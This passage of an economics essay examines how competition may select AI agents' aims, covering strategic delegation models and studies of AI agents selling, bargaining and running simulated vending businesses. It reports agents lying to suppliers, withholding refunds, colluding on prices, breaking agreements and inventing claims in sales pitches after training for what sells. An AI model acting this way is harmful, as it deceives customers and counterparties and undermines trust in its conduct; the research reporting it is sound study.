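The argument covers only aims that can wait. Suppose the large owner spends its 4% on treating people who are ill this year. It could keep its share of wealth by copying the thrifty owner, but it would then abandon the patients it cares about. If it keeps spending, its share shrinks, but it also gets much of what it wants, because it has spent nearly seven times as much as its rival by the time their wealth is equal. Its choice to keep spending is not a mistake, but it leaves less and less of the world's wealth with people who care about present patients.

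Christiano deals with this by setting aside people's near-term preferences. He grants that someone who cares less about the long run has less long-run influence, but he considers this a one-time disadvantage. That would be right if the large owner divided its fortune at the start. It could give away half of its 90% immediately, invest the rest exactly as the thrifty owner does, and keep about 82% of the remaining wealth indefinitely. But the disadvantage recurs if the owner cares about each year's patients, because every year brings new patients and a new reason to spend.

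Wei Dai, in a comment on the essay, thinks that even a one-time disadvantage could lose much of the future's potential value, if people would on reflection have wanted to care more about the future. He also doubts that people can copy strategies they do not understand. An obedient AI that acts on its owner's mistakes may do worse than a rival that plans without them. Christiano answers that the owner need not direct the details. An instruction such as "start a car company" would repeat the owner's errors, so it would be better to tell the AI to make money and then ensure that the owner keeps control of the company and its profits. The difficulty then becomes staying in control rather than choosing investments. Christiano also worries that people may hand their resources to an AI with different aims because it seems like a good idea at the time.

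Owners have to act on some values while they are growing their wealth. For example, an owner who refuses to mislead customers cannot put off being honest for fifty years. Carlsmith mentions moral constraints of this kind as possible disadvantages even for someone whose AI does exactly what it is told. Whether honesty slows growth depends on the market, since customers may reward it.

Carlsmith's hardest case is "locust-like" value systems, held by agents whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian or a paperclip maximizer cannot do the same without destroying the resources it hoped to use. A more ordinary example would be a timber company that clears an entire forest to pay for its next purchase. A rival that wants to own forests in a hundred years cannot cut as many trees.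 Two owners who both want resources for later might agree to slow down, but an owner that wants only expansion gains nothing from such an agreement.

Robin Hanson's *On Evolved Values* goes further, arguing that in any environment with enough selection, descendants, whether biological or artificial, will come to value having more descendants as an abstract goal in itself. This seems to contradict Christiano, since a patient altruist can grow just as fast as someone who wants growth for its own sake. But if some managers of altruistic funds decide each year to spend the money on hospitals, those funds stop competing for growth, while owners who only want to grow keep reinvesting. Hanson's outcome is therefore more likely where aims drift or the temptation to spend is strong, and Christiano's is more likely where owners can bind their successors to a plan. Even a binding plan has to include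 a point at which spending starts, and that spending reduces the fund's share.

### How strong selection has been so far

Selection among firms has been real but fairly weak. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American factories that made nearly uniform products such as concrete, sugar and cardboard boxes. This let them measure physical efficiency, meaning how much a factory produced from its inputs, separately from the prices it charged. Less profitable factories were more likely to close, but differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in physical efficiency. A wasteful factory could therefore outlast a more efficient one if it had loyal customers.

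Selection depends on better firms growing faster as well as on worse firms closing. Alex Coad's *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007) found that among French manufacturers, a firm's profit rate was a very weak predictor of its later growth. Many profitable firms evidently use the money for something else or don't want to expand. If that remained true, the covariance between having good agents and growing would be small, and competition among firms would change the population of agents slowly.

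AI could weaken some of the reasons owners keep their firms small. A restaurant owner might not open a second branch because good managers are hard to find and supervising them is tiring. An agent that could copy the first branch's management would remove those reasons, though the owner might still prefer to run only one branch. Evidence from human-run firms may therefore understate how strongly profits would lead to growth in firms run by AI agents.

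Selection among firms also differs from selection among the people who own them. If one firm pays out its profits and another reinvests them, a shareholder in the first can use the dividends to buy shares in the second and lose nothing as the first falls behind. If everyone held the same index fund, no investor would gain on another when one firm did better than the rest. The firms' policies, including their instructions to agents, could still spread through the economy as some firms outgrew others. A family that values caution could stay rich while the firms it owns become less cautious.

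There is better evidence that fortunes differ in the ways selection requires. Trammell cites research showing that the rich have tended to save more than the poor. He also cites Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), by Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and colleagues, found in Norwegian tax records that some people persistently earned higher returns than others, and that returns tended to rise with wealth.

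Yet individual fortunes have not usually stayed on top. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu report in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that fewer than one in ten of the people on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, from 1982, were still on it in 2014. Some had died, and others were overtaken by founders of new companies. This turnover shows that other forces have been strong enough to hide any advantage of thrift among the very richest. Thrift may still have an advantage, because a family's fortune can drop off the list while growing faster than average.

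Trammell argues that in the past, accumulating capital limited itself. Workers and machines needed each other, so when the rich built more machines, wages rose and the return on each machine fell. He compares this to the owners of oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well earns more, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Machines that need no workers would keep their value much better as they multiplied, so the centuries in which labour was scarce would be a poor guide to how fortunes behave once such machines exist. Even in those centuries, though, the patient would have gained on the impatient in Becker's model if nothing else had intervened.

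### What slows it down

Many taxes hardly affect the owners' shares. The table shows the effect of taxes using the large and thrifty owners again, who start with shares of 90% and 10% and earn 8% before tax. The calculations assume that the owners do not change their spending in response and that the government spends the revenue elsewhere.

| Policy | Large owner's growth | Thrifty owner's growth | Years until they draw level |
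|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7% | 77 |
| A tax of half of each owner's returns | 0% | 3% | 74 |
| A yearly levy of 2.8% on everyone's wealth | 1.1% | 4% | 77 |
| A yearly levy of 2.8% on the thrifty owner's wealth alone | 4% | 4% | Never |
| A rule that everyone must spend at least 4% of their wealth | 4% | 4% | Never |

A tax that slows both owners' growth equally still lets the faster-growing one gain share. To keep their shares constant, the government has to take more from that owner. Governments can't easily identify the fastest growers in advance, so they usually tax size instead. In this example, a progressive wealth tax would at first fall mainly on the large owner and help the thrifty one catch up. It would hold back the thrifty owner only once that owner had become large too. Trammell considers progressive taxes on capital essential if a society wants to keep wealth widely spread.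 He thinks that if large investors earn higher returns, even a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned in equal payments, would eventually allow complete concentration of wealth.

Taxes can also let newcomers catch up. Alexander thinks it quite likely that voters would eventually tax capital enough to push its after-tax return below the economy's growth rate. Old fortunes would then shrink relative to the economy, however thrifty their owners were.

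The spending rule in the last row has a precedent, since American foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets a year. Trammell suggests that a similar minimum for individuals could stop heavy savers from outgrowing other owners, but warns that 5% would have little effect if returns were many times higher. At an 80% return, a foundation that paid out 5% would grow at 75% and easily outgrow an owner who spent half its income.

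Inheritance divides fortunes, but it weakens selection only when heirs have different habits from the people who left them the money. If a rich parent leaves everything to four children in equal parts, and each of them does the same, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. With thirty years between generations, that reduces each heir's fortune as much as losing about 4.6 points of growth a year. But if all sixteen grandchildren are as thrifty as their grandparent, the share of wealth under thrifty management does not change. Heirs have often squandered fortunes, and Trammell counts this as an important limit on how long fortunes last. He expects more families to prevent it with trusts that pay descendants slowly, and he notes that AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than people are. If a founder bound an agent to reinvest for two centuries, that would remove much of the change in habits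 between generations that has protected other people's share of wealth.

New firms have also slowed the concentration of wealth, though Trammell expects this to stop once AI founds them. Antitrust law may help newcomers by keeping incumbents from shutting them out, but it limits firms more than their owners' wealth. When the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in the successor companies and became richer as they rose in value.

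Most of these brakes depend on governments that can enforce them, and owners can move their capital elsewhere. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, but at a 100% return this takes a year. If machines no longer need skilled workers nearby, owners can also build in almost any country that offers better terms. Today other countries can punish a small tax haven at little cost to themselves, but Trammell fears that a haven that attracted enough self-sufficient capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

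## Why owners may choose agents more bent on growth than they are

Owners who want growth tell their agents to pursue it, but an owner who wants only profit may also gain by making its agent put more weight on growth than the owner does. Economists call it strategic delegation when an owner gives an agent a different aim from its own because rivals will respond to that aim.

The idea comes from the study of bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who would accept $16,000. If both know the seller would accept that price and the buyer negotiates in person, the seller can hold out for more. But if a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, because the agent has no power to pay more.

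An agent can also help because it has interests of its own. In Schelling's example, a driver is settling a claim after an accident. The driver's threat to sue is not very believable, but the insurance company's is, because the company will have later claims to settle and needs a reputation for carrying out its threats.

In 1985, John Vickers applied this reasoning to firms that hire managers. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) developed it further. In these models, owners who want profit set their managers' incentives, and then the managers compete. The mathematics is the same if the managers are AI agents.

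### Two firms choosing how much to sell

Suppose two cement companies, North and South, each let an AI agent decide how much to produce. The more they produce between them, the lower the price. The margin, meaning the price of a tonne minus its cost, is

margin = 12 − North's output − South's output

in dollars, with output in millions of tonnes. If South produces *r* and North produces *q*, North's profit is *q* × (12 − *r* − *q*). The two numbers in this product always add up to 12 − *r*, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. An agent that maximises North's profit therefore produces

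*q* = (12 − *r*) / 2

South's agent follows the same rule. Both rules are satisfied only if each company produces 4 million tonnes, which gives each a margin of $4 a tonne and a profit of $16 million.

Now North's owner tells its agent to act as if each tonne cost $3 less than it does. The agent maximises *q* × (15 − *r* − *q*), so it produces (15 − *r*) / 2. South's agent still subtracts North's output from 12 and produces half the result. Solving the two rules together gives 6 million tonnes for North and 3 million for South. The margin falls to $3, and North earns $18 million while South earns $9 million. North's agent is no longer maximising profit, but its owner makes more profit because South's agent has cut its output.

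In Vickers's model, managers maximize profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. In Fershtman and Judd's, owners have managers maximize a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue. If a tonne really costs $10 to produce, a manager told to put 70% of the weight on profit and 30% on revenue will act as if it costs $7. Both instructions make the agent favor growth more than its owner does.

South's owner can do the same. Let *s* be the pretended cost reduction for North's agent and *t* the one for South's. The agents' rules then give

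North's output = 4 + (2*s* − *t*) / 3

margin = 4 − (*s* + *t*) / 3

North's profit is the product of these. Twice the margin plus North's output always comes to 12 − *t*, whatever *s* is, so the product is largest when North's output is twice the margin. That happens when

*s* = 3 − *t* / 4

If South's owner asks only for profit, *t* is 0 and North's best choice of *s* is 3, as above. If each owner chooses the best instruction given the other's, *s* and *t* are both 2.4. Each company then produces 4.8 million tonnes at a margin of $2.40 a tonne and earns $11.52 million.

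Suppose North's owner then goes back to asking only for profit, while South's owner keeps the same instruction. With *s* at 0 and *t* at 2.4, North produces 3.2 million tonnes and South 5.6 million, at a margin of $3.20 a tonne. North earns $10.24 million and South $17.92 million.

| Instructions to the agents | Output, North and South (million tonnes) | Margin | Profit, North and South ($ million) |
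|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 and 4 | $4.00 | 16 and 16 |
| North's agent acts as if costs were $3 lower | 6 and 3 | $3.00 | 18 and 9 |
| Both act as if costs were $2.40 lower | 4.8 and 4.8 | $2.40 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| Only South's agent acts as if costs were $2.40 lower | 3.2 and 5.6 | $3.20 | 10.24 and 17.92 |

If the owners can choose only between plain profit and the $2.40 instruction, each does better with the $2.40 instruction whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, each earns $4.48 million less than if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If North alone switches back to plain profit, its profit falls by 11% and South's rises by 56%. If both then reinvest what they earn, the resulting gap in wealth grows over time.

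When both agents push for sales, the two owners together lose about $9 million, but buyers gain about $14 million from cheaper and more plentiful cement. Fershtman and Judd also show that a company with lower costs than its rival makes a larger share of the total output than it would if both agents maximised profit. So growth-seeking agents can make an industry more efficient even though its owners would all prefer agents less bent on growth.

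Strategic delegation matters most in industries with a few large firms. A monopolist has no rivals whose output it could reduce, so it gains nothing by pursuing anything but profit. With two or three identical firms, the best pretended cost reduction is $2.40. With ten it is about $1.07, and with a hundred it is only 12 cents, because no single firm can make the others cut their output much.

### What rivals must see and believe

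North's instruction works only if South's agent knows about it and cuts production in response. Suppose North's owner gives the $3 instruction in secret. South's agent expects an ordinary rival and goes on producing 4 million tonnes. North's agent produces 5.5 million, the margin drops to $2.50, and North earns $13.75 million instead of $16 million.

South must also believe that the instruction will last. Once South has cut its output to 3 million tonnes, North's owner would want to quietly switch its agent back to maximising profit. The agent would then produce 4.5 million tonnes and earn $20.25 million, compared with $18 million under the announced instruction. If South's owner expects this, it has no reason to let its agent cut output.

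Fershtman and Judd consider both conditions reasonable for human managers. Firms don't often change managers' contracts, and rivals who meet repeatedly can work out what each other's managers are paid to do. Owners also want their managers' incentives to be known, because rivals can't respond to an incentive they don't know about.

South could defend itself against an aggressive rival by ordering its agent to produce exactly 4 million tonnes whatever happens. North could not then make South's agent cut output, and would have no reason to ask its own agent for anything but profit. But an owner rarely knows in advance what demand and costs will be, and it hires an agent partly to adjust to them. An agent that adjusts to the market will also adjust to an aggressive rival, so the flexibility that makes it useful also lets rivals push its output down.

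Uncertainty about costs also makes owners more careful. If a tonne always costs $10, each owner's best instruction puts 24% of the weight on revenue. Suppose instead that the cost is equally likely to be $6 or $14, and the owners must set the weights before they know which. Fershtman and Judd's formula then gives a best weight on revenue of about 16% if the two companies' costs vary independently and 18% if they always move together. Companies that rent the same AI model or run their agents on the same chips would probably have costs that move together, so their owners would have slightly more reason to push for sales than if their costs varied independently.

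### When firms compete on price

Many companies set prices rather than quantities, and this can reverse the result. Suppose two shoe companies sell different brands, and each sells

20 − 3 × its own markup + 2 × its rival's markup

thousand pairs, where the markup is the price minus the cost of a pair. If both agents maximise profit, each charges a markup of $5, sells 15,000 pairs and earns $75,000. But if one company raises its price, the other's agent will raise its own price somewhat, because it can now do so without losing as many customers. Each owner therefore gains by making its agent less eager for sales. The best instruction for both is to act as if a pair cost $1.33 more than it does. Markups then rise to $6, sales fall to 14,000 pairs and each company earns $84,000.

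Sklivas finds the same contrast. Compared with firms that maximise profit, those that choose quantities behave more as they would under perfect competition, and those that choose prices behave more as if they were colluding. The price-setting owners earn more because their customers pay higher prices, so a less aggressive agent is not necessarily good for the public.

Hadfield and Koh say a developer might profit from this by selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high, which they call "backdoor collusion". They also point out that an agent's value to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have. An agent that exploits calm rivals may be worth more when most firms use calm agents.

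The most growth-oriented agent, then, is not always the one an owner should choose. But economic selection depends on relative growth, and a choice that lowers an owner's profit can still put the owner ahead of a rival. If only one shoe company goes back to an agent that maximises profit, it earns about $82,700 while its less aggressive rival earns $76,200. The more aggressive company earns less than before, but it now takes more than half of the pair's profits.

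Whether that counts as success depends on how many owners there are. If these two owned the whole economy, the aggressive one would gain share, but if they were two among thousands and the others earned $84,000 each in similar markets, both would fall behind the average. A large economy with many separate markets therefore selects against aggression that lowers the owner's profit, even if it lowers the nearest rival's profit more. In an economy that a few owners dominate, aggression can increase an owner's share even when it reduces that owner's profit. For example, if South's cement agent acts as if costs were $2.40 lower, North could tell its agent to act as if they were $6 lower. North's profit would fall from $11.52 million to $8.64 million, but South's would fall to $4.32 million.

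### Which aims spread when nobody plans them

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, ask which preferences would survive if people were randomly paired to play a game. Players act on their preferences, but their success depends on the game's actual payoffs, which may differ from what they prefer. So an AI agent that values sales would spread only if valuing sales brought in more profit.

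If players can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players' combined payoff is as large as the game allows. Any stable outcome when preferences are hidden must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, in which no player could earn more by changing only their own action. In the cement market, this equilibrium is 4 million tonnes and $16 million each. An agent with a hidden preference for sales earns less than the others and dies out.

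Visible preferences lead to efficiency here, though they left North and South worse off, because Dekel and colleagues allow much richer preferences than Fershtman and Judd, whose owners can adjust only the weights on profit and sales. Imagine an agent that produces 3 million tonnes when it faces an agent of its own kind and 6 million when it faces any other. Against an ordinary profit-maximising agent it earns $18 million, while the other cuts its output to 3 million tonnes and earns only $9 million. Two agents of the new kind also earn $18 million each, which is the highest combined profit two firms can make in this market. Such agents could spread quickly and then coexist without driving down each other's profits.

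Their peace would be a cartel that put only 6 million tonnes of cement on the market instead of 8 million. "Efficient" in this result refers only to the players, not their customers. The result also depends on agents recognising their own kind. A counterfeit that looked identical but produced 4.5 million tonnes would earn $20.25 million at the genuine agent's expense.

Other work on delegation also suggests that aggression is not the only possible result. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the contracts, any outcome in which no owner could do better without another doing worse can become the game's only equilibrium. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* shows that contracts keep their strategic value even when owners can renegotiate them before they become common knowledge. Owners can then use them to reach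 many different outcomes, including the one that maximises their joint profit. In the cement market, that outcome would give each owner up to $18 million rather than $11.52 million.

In *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, Pardo (2017) describes a surprising earlier result, that a signal which fully reveals an opponent's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome even if players receive it very rarely. But Pardo finds that if the signal reveals almost nothing, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who alone changes action does worse) stays stable however often players receive it. Seeing a rival's instructions rarely but reliably could therefore matter more than constantly receiving vague information about them.

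### Choosing the aims of an AI agent

AI agents make strategic delegation easier because owners can shape an agent's aims more freely than an employer can shape an employee's. A company that wants a negotiator who does not mind losing a deal has to find such a person or design a bonus that makes someone act like one. With an AI agent, it might only have to add a sentence to the instructions. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a preference selection game, in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the available gains. They warn that it could become a "race to the bottom" that destroys those gains.

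Suppose randomly paired agents bargain over $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent told to be tough insists on $60, so two tough agents never agree. An agent told to be accommodating accepts the remaining $40 from a tough agent and splits the money equally with another accommodating one. If owners keep switching to whichever instruction earns more, a fifth of the agents end up tough. Both kinds then earn $48 on average, and only 4% of the bargains fail.

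If owners can choose tougher agents that insist on $90, four fifths of the agents end up tough, 64% of the bargains fail and the average owner gets $18. If people find it awkward to insist on $90 and AI agents do not, the freedom to choose an agent's aims could cost owners most of what they were bargaining for. Unlike cheaper cement, a failed bargain benefits nobody. Schelling noticed the same danger with his house buyer, because a seller just as firmly committed to $19,000 would not sell.

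AI agents might also avoid this better than people can, since an owner could show a rival its agent's code. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that base their behaviour on each other's source code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, this lets two players cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if, and only if, the other program is an exact copy of itself, so neither player gains by submitting a different one. North and South could use such programs to hold both agents to plain profit maximisation, although a competition authority might well object.

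It is hard for an owner to prove to rivals that the program it shows them is the one it uses. It can show them an agent's instructions and replace them a few hours later without anyone outside the company seeing the change, whereas rivals would probably notice if a firm dismissed its sales director. Hadfield and Koh note that the standing instructions of commercial AI systems are generally hidden anyway. If rivals cannot check the instructions, they have little reason to retreat when an owner announces that its agent will pursue growth, and the theory then predicts that owners will mostly instruct their agents to pursue profit.

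Rivals may find a disposition that the developer trained into the model more credible than an instruction. A deployer that rents a model without access to its weights cannot quickly retrain it, and rivals can rent the same model and observe its behavior. Fershtman and Judd mention a similar option for human firms, in which an owner who wants to deter rivals with advertising hires people already known for advertising aggressively. If many other customers relied on the model staying the same, the developer would be in much the same position as Schelling's insurance company.

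An owner that can change its agent's aims at any moment cannot easily commit to them, so it may do better by deliberately giving up some residual control and using an agent it cannot alter. If so, competition would affect agents' trained dispositions as well as their instructions. Nobody yet knows how common this will be. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the evolution of delegation to AI as an open research problem. It also points out that existing models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat the AI agents as independent, when in practice they may act for companies with competing interests.

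## What competition has done to AI agents so far

Researchers can already test two parts of the selection argument: whether competition changes the agents that firms own, and whether owners gain by delegating more or by using more aggressive agents. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which AI models sell to, bargain with or compete against other AI models. The 2026 evidence on real firms mostly measures how much work gets done rather than how fast the firms grow.

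### Training agents on what sells

A firm could have its agent write several sales pitches for each product, see which ones customers prefer and train the agent on the winners. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) tried this on two small open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For all three tasks, El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

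For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short biographies such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained models in two ways. One method used only the version that most of the audience preferred, while the other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed against the same model without the training on new items, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. El and Zou also had GPT-4o check the texts for misbehaviour.

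The paper's abstract pairs gains with harms from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained with the simpler method, while the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The table covers only text feedback and lists each gain with the harms from the same run.

| Model and task | Rise in win rate (points) | Share of texts that GPT-4o flagged, before and after training |
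|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.28% and 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.91% and 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.08% and 6.41%; populist language: 23.02% and 24.97% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.70% and 7.23%; populist language: 26.69% and 29.87% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.78% and 5.53%; encouraging unsafe acts: 0.98% and 1.37% |
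| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.66% and 4.79%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.60% and 1.86% |

"Disinformation" here means any figure that does not appear in the source. For example, one post gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78.

Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. The rise may be noise, because GPT-4o checked each set three times and its counts for the untrained model varied by more than this increase. The changes on social media were larger but went in opposite directions, with Qwen's invented figures nearly tripling and Llama's falling by more than a quarter. Misbehaviour also did not always come with success, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

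El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but the effects on harmful behavior were mixed. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, and this time every measurement after training was higher than any before it. The effects of competition on an agent therefore seem to depend heavily on who is judging.

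The gain in sales also appeared with human participants, who preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback to the untrained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56%). But they only read the pitches. One of the trained model's pitches described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A real customer could return the case and leave a bad review, and a regulator could fine the seller. El and Zou's simulation did not include laws or reputation, and they accept that real users might penalise invented claims. Larger models might also respond differently to the same training.

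Developers can limit this kind of training when firms rent their models. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but it let them train the model for sales and social media. A firm with its own copy of an open-weight model can train it without passing such a check.

Simulations with AI buyers become more realistic if shoppers send AI agents to buy for them. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had a seller's agent rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. The product's average gain in market share ranged from 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping, though only a quarter of the experiments showed a significant increase. An update to the shopping model might erase this advantage and force the seller's agent to adapt again.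 When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

When both sides of a sale use AI agents, the owner with the weaker agent tends to get a worse deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, houses and electronics in simulated sales based on real retail prices. Compared with sales in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less.

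The sellers' losses are measured as a share of the price, so the percentage loss in profit could be much larger. A dealer who buys a car for $8,000 and normally sells it for $10,000 makes $2,000, but only $600 if the price drops by 14%. These comparisons rest on only 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal, but they suggest that a firm using a poor sales agent could quickly fall behind its competitors.

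Tougher agents did not always make more profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on the sales it completed, but it completed so few that several other models made more in total. Buyers' agents also haggled less when they had more to spend, and average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budgets. A rich owner who tells an agent its full budget may therefore lose some of the advantage of having more money. Some agents went over their owners' budgets, most often Qwen2.5-7B, which did so in about 12% of cases.

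Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees gave Claude agents lists of things to sell and buy and a budget of $100 each. The agents then traded for a week without human intervention. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets, and in two of them it randomly gave about half the participants the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

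For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what their Haiku agent got them. People who do not know they are getting worse deals have little reason to switch agents, so better bargaining agents may spread slowly through customer choice. But money still moves to the owners of the stronger agents.

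Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made much less difference than using a better model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. The instructions were private, so this result fits the theory that aggressive instructions help only when rivals can see and believe them. But the test was small and took place among colleagues, some of whom wanted to seem nice, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

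Patience may affect bargaining results more than capability does. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines bargaining between buyers and suppliers. Stronger models from the same family got better terms in both roles, and the strongest made more profit as sellers by holding out longer. Differences in capability within a family shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points, while differences in patience shifted it by about 40. An owner with large cash reserves can usually wait, so the effect of patience could favour rich owners even if everyone rents the same model.

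### Agents that run businesses

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, put GPT-4 in charge of firms much like the two cement companies, except that these firms also chose how much to invest in lowering costs. Each agent saw its own past decisions and results, along with the market's price and total output. GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium when it competed against a program that always produced the equilibrium quantity, or against one that chose its most profitable output given the previous round.

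When two GPT-4 agents faced each other in nine runs of 300 rounds, they produced as little as half the equilibrium quantity. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price, and at times prices more than doubled. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion. They doubt that the agents simply failed to optimise, because the agents invested close to the best amount and had found the right output against other opponents. That does not prove that the agents intended to collude. Hadfield and Koh cite work on simpler learning algorithms in which high prices may have arisen because the algorithms explored too little, and forcing them to explore more brought prices down. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

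The reason to expand was clearer in a market with five unequal firms. The four largest held back output, and prices rose 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The smallest, which started with a 5% market share, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and at times made over twice its equilibrium profit. If firms reinvested their profits, the smallest would gain on the others. But its extra profit depended on its rivals holding back. When Deshpande and Jacobson had the two largest firms choose their most profitable output given the previous round, prices fell almost to equilibrium and the smallest firm stopped producing far above its usual level.

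Simulated businesses also provide a rough test of whether ruthless conduct earns more money. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a vending machine business for a simulated year, with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model must deal with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. In a separate version, the Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place.

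Some misconduct made money. Claude World, an unofficial site, says Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier, and saved hundreds of dollars by not paying refunds. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had finished with just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The unpaid refunds can explain only part of that lead, and the rest may reflect skill as much as dishonesty.

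In other tests, ruthless models lost. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used clean tactics in the Arena and beat Claude Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. That article relies on posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

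In July, GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, TechFeed reported. Sol had suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), but its lead of about $400 in one round could easily be luck. Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the version where each model runs its business alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 breaking agreements with its rivals but mistakenly places that record in the competitive version, which makes breaking agreements look more profitable than it was.

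Agents that behaved better did not reliably earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that fixed prices less often than its predecessors and earned less. An owner who chose agents by earnings would have dropped it. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less, so its better conduct was probably not the only reason for its low earnings. To separate the effects of conduct and skill, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that differed only in their willingness to cheat.

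Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does. If so, there is a risk that developers have removed obvious misconduct and left the subtle kind, as happened with the agents whose exaggerations got past a reviewer. Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It might treat real customers better, so the test may not show how it would behave in a real shop.

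### What firms have gained

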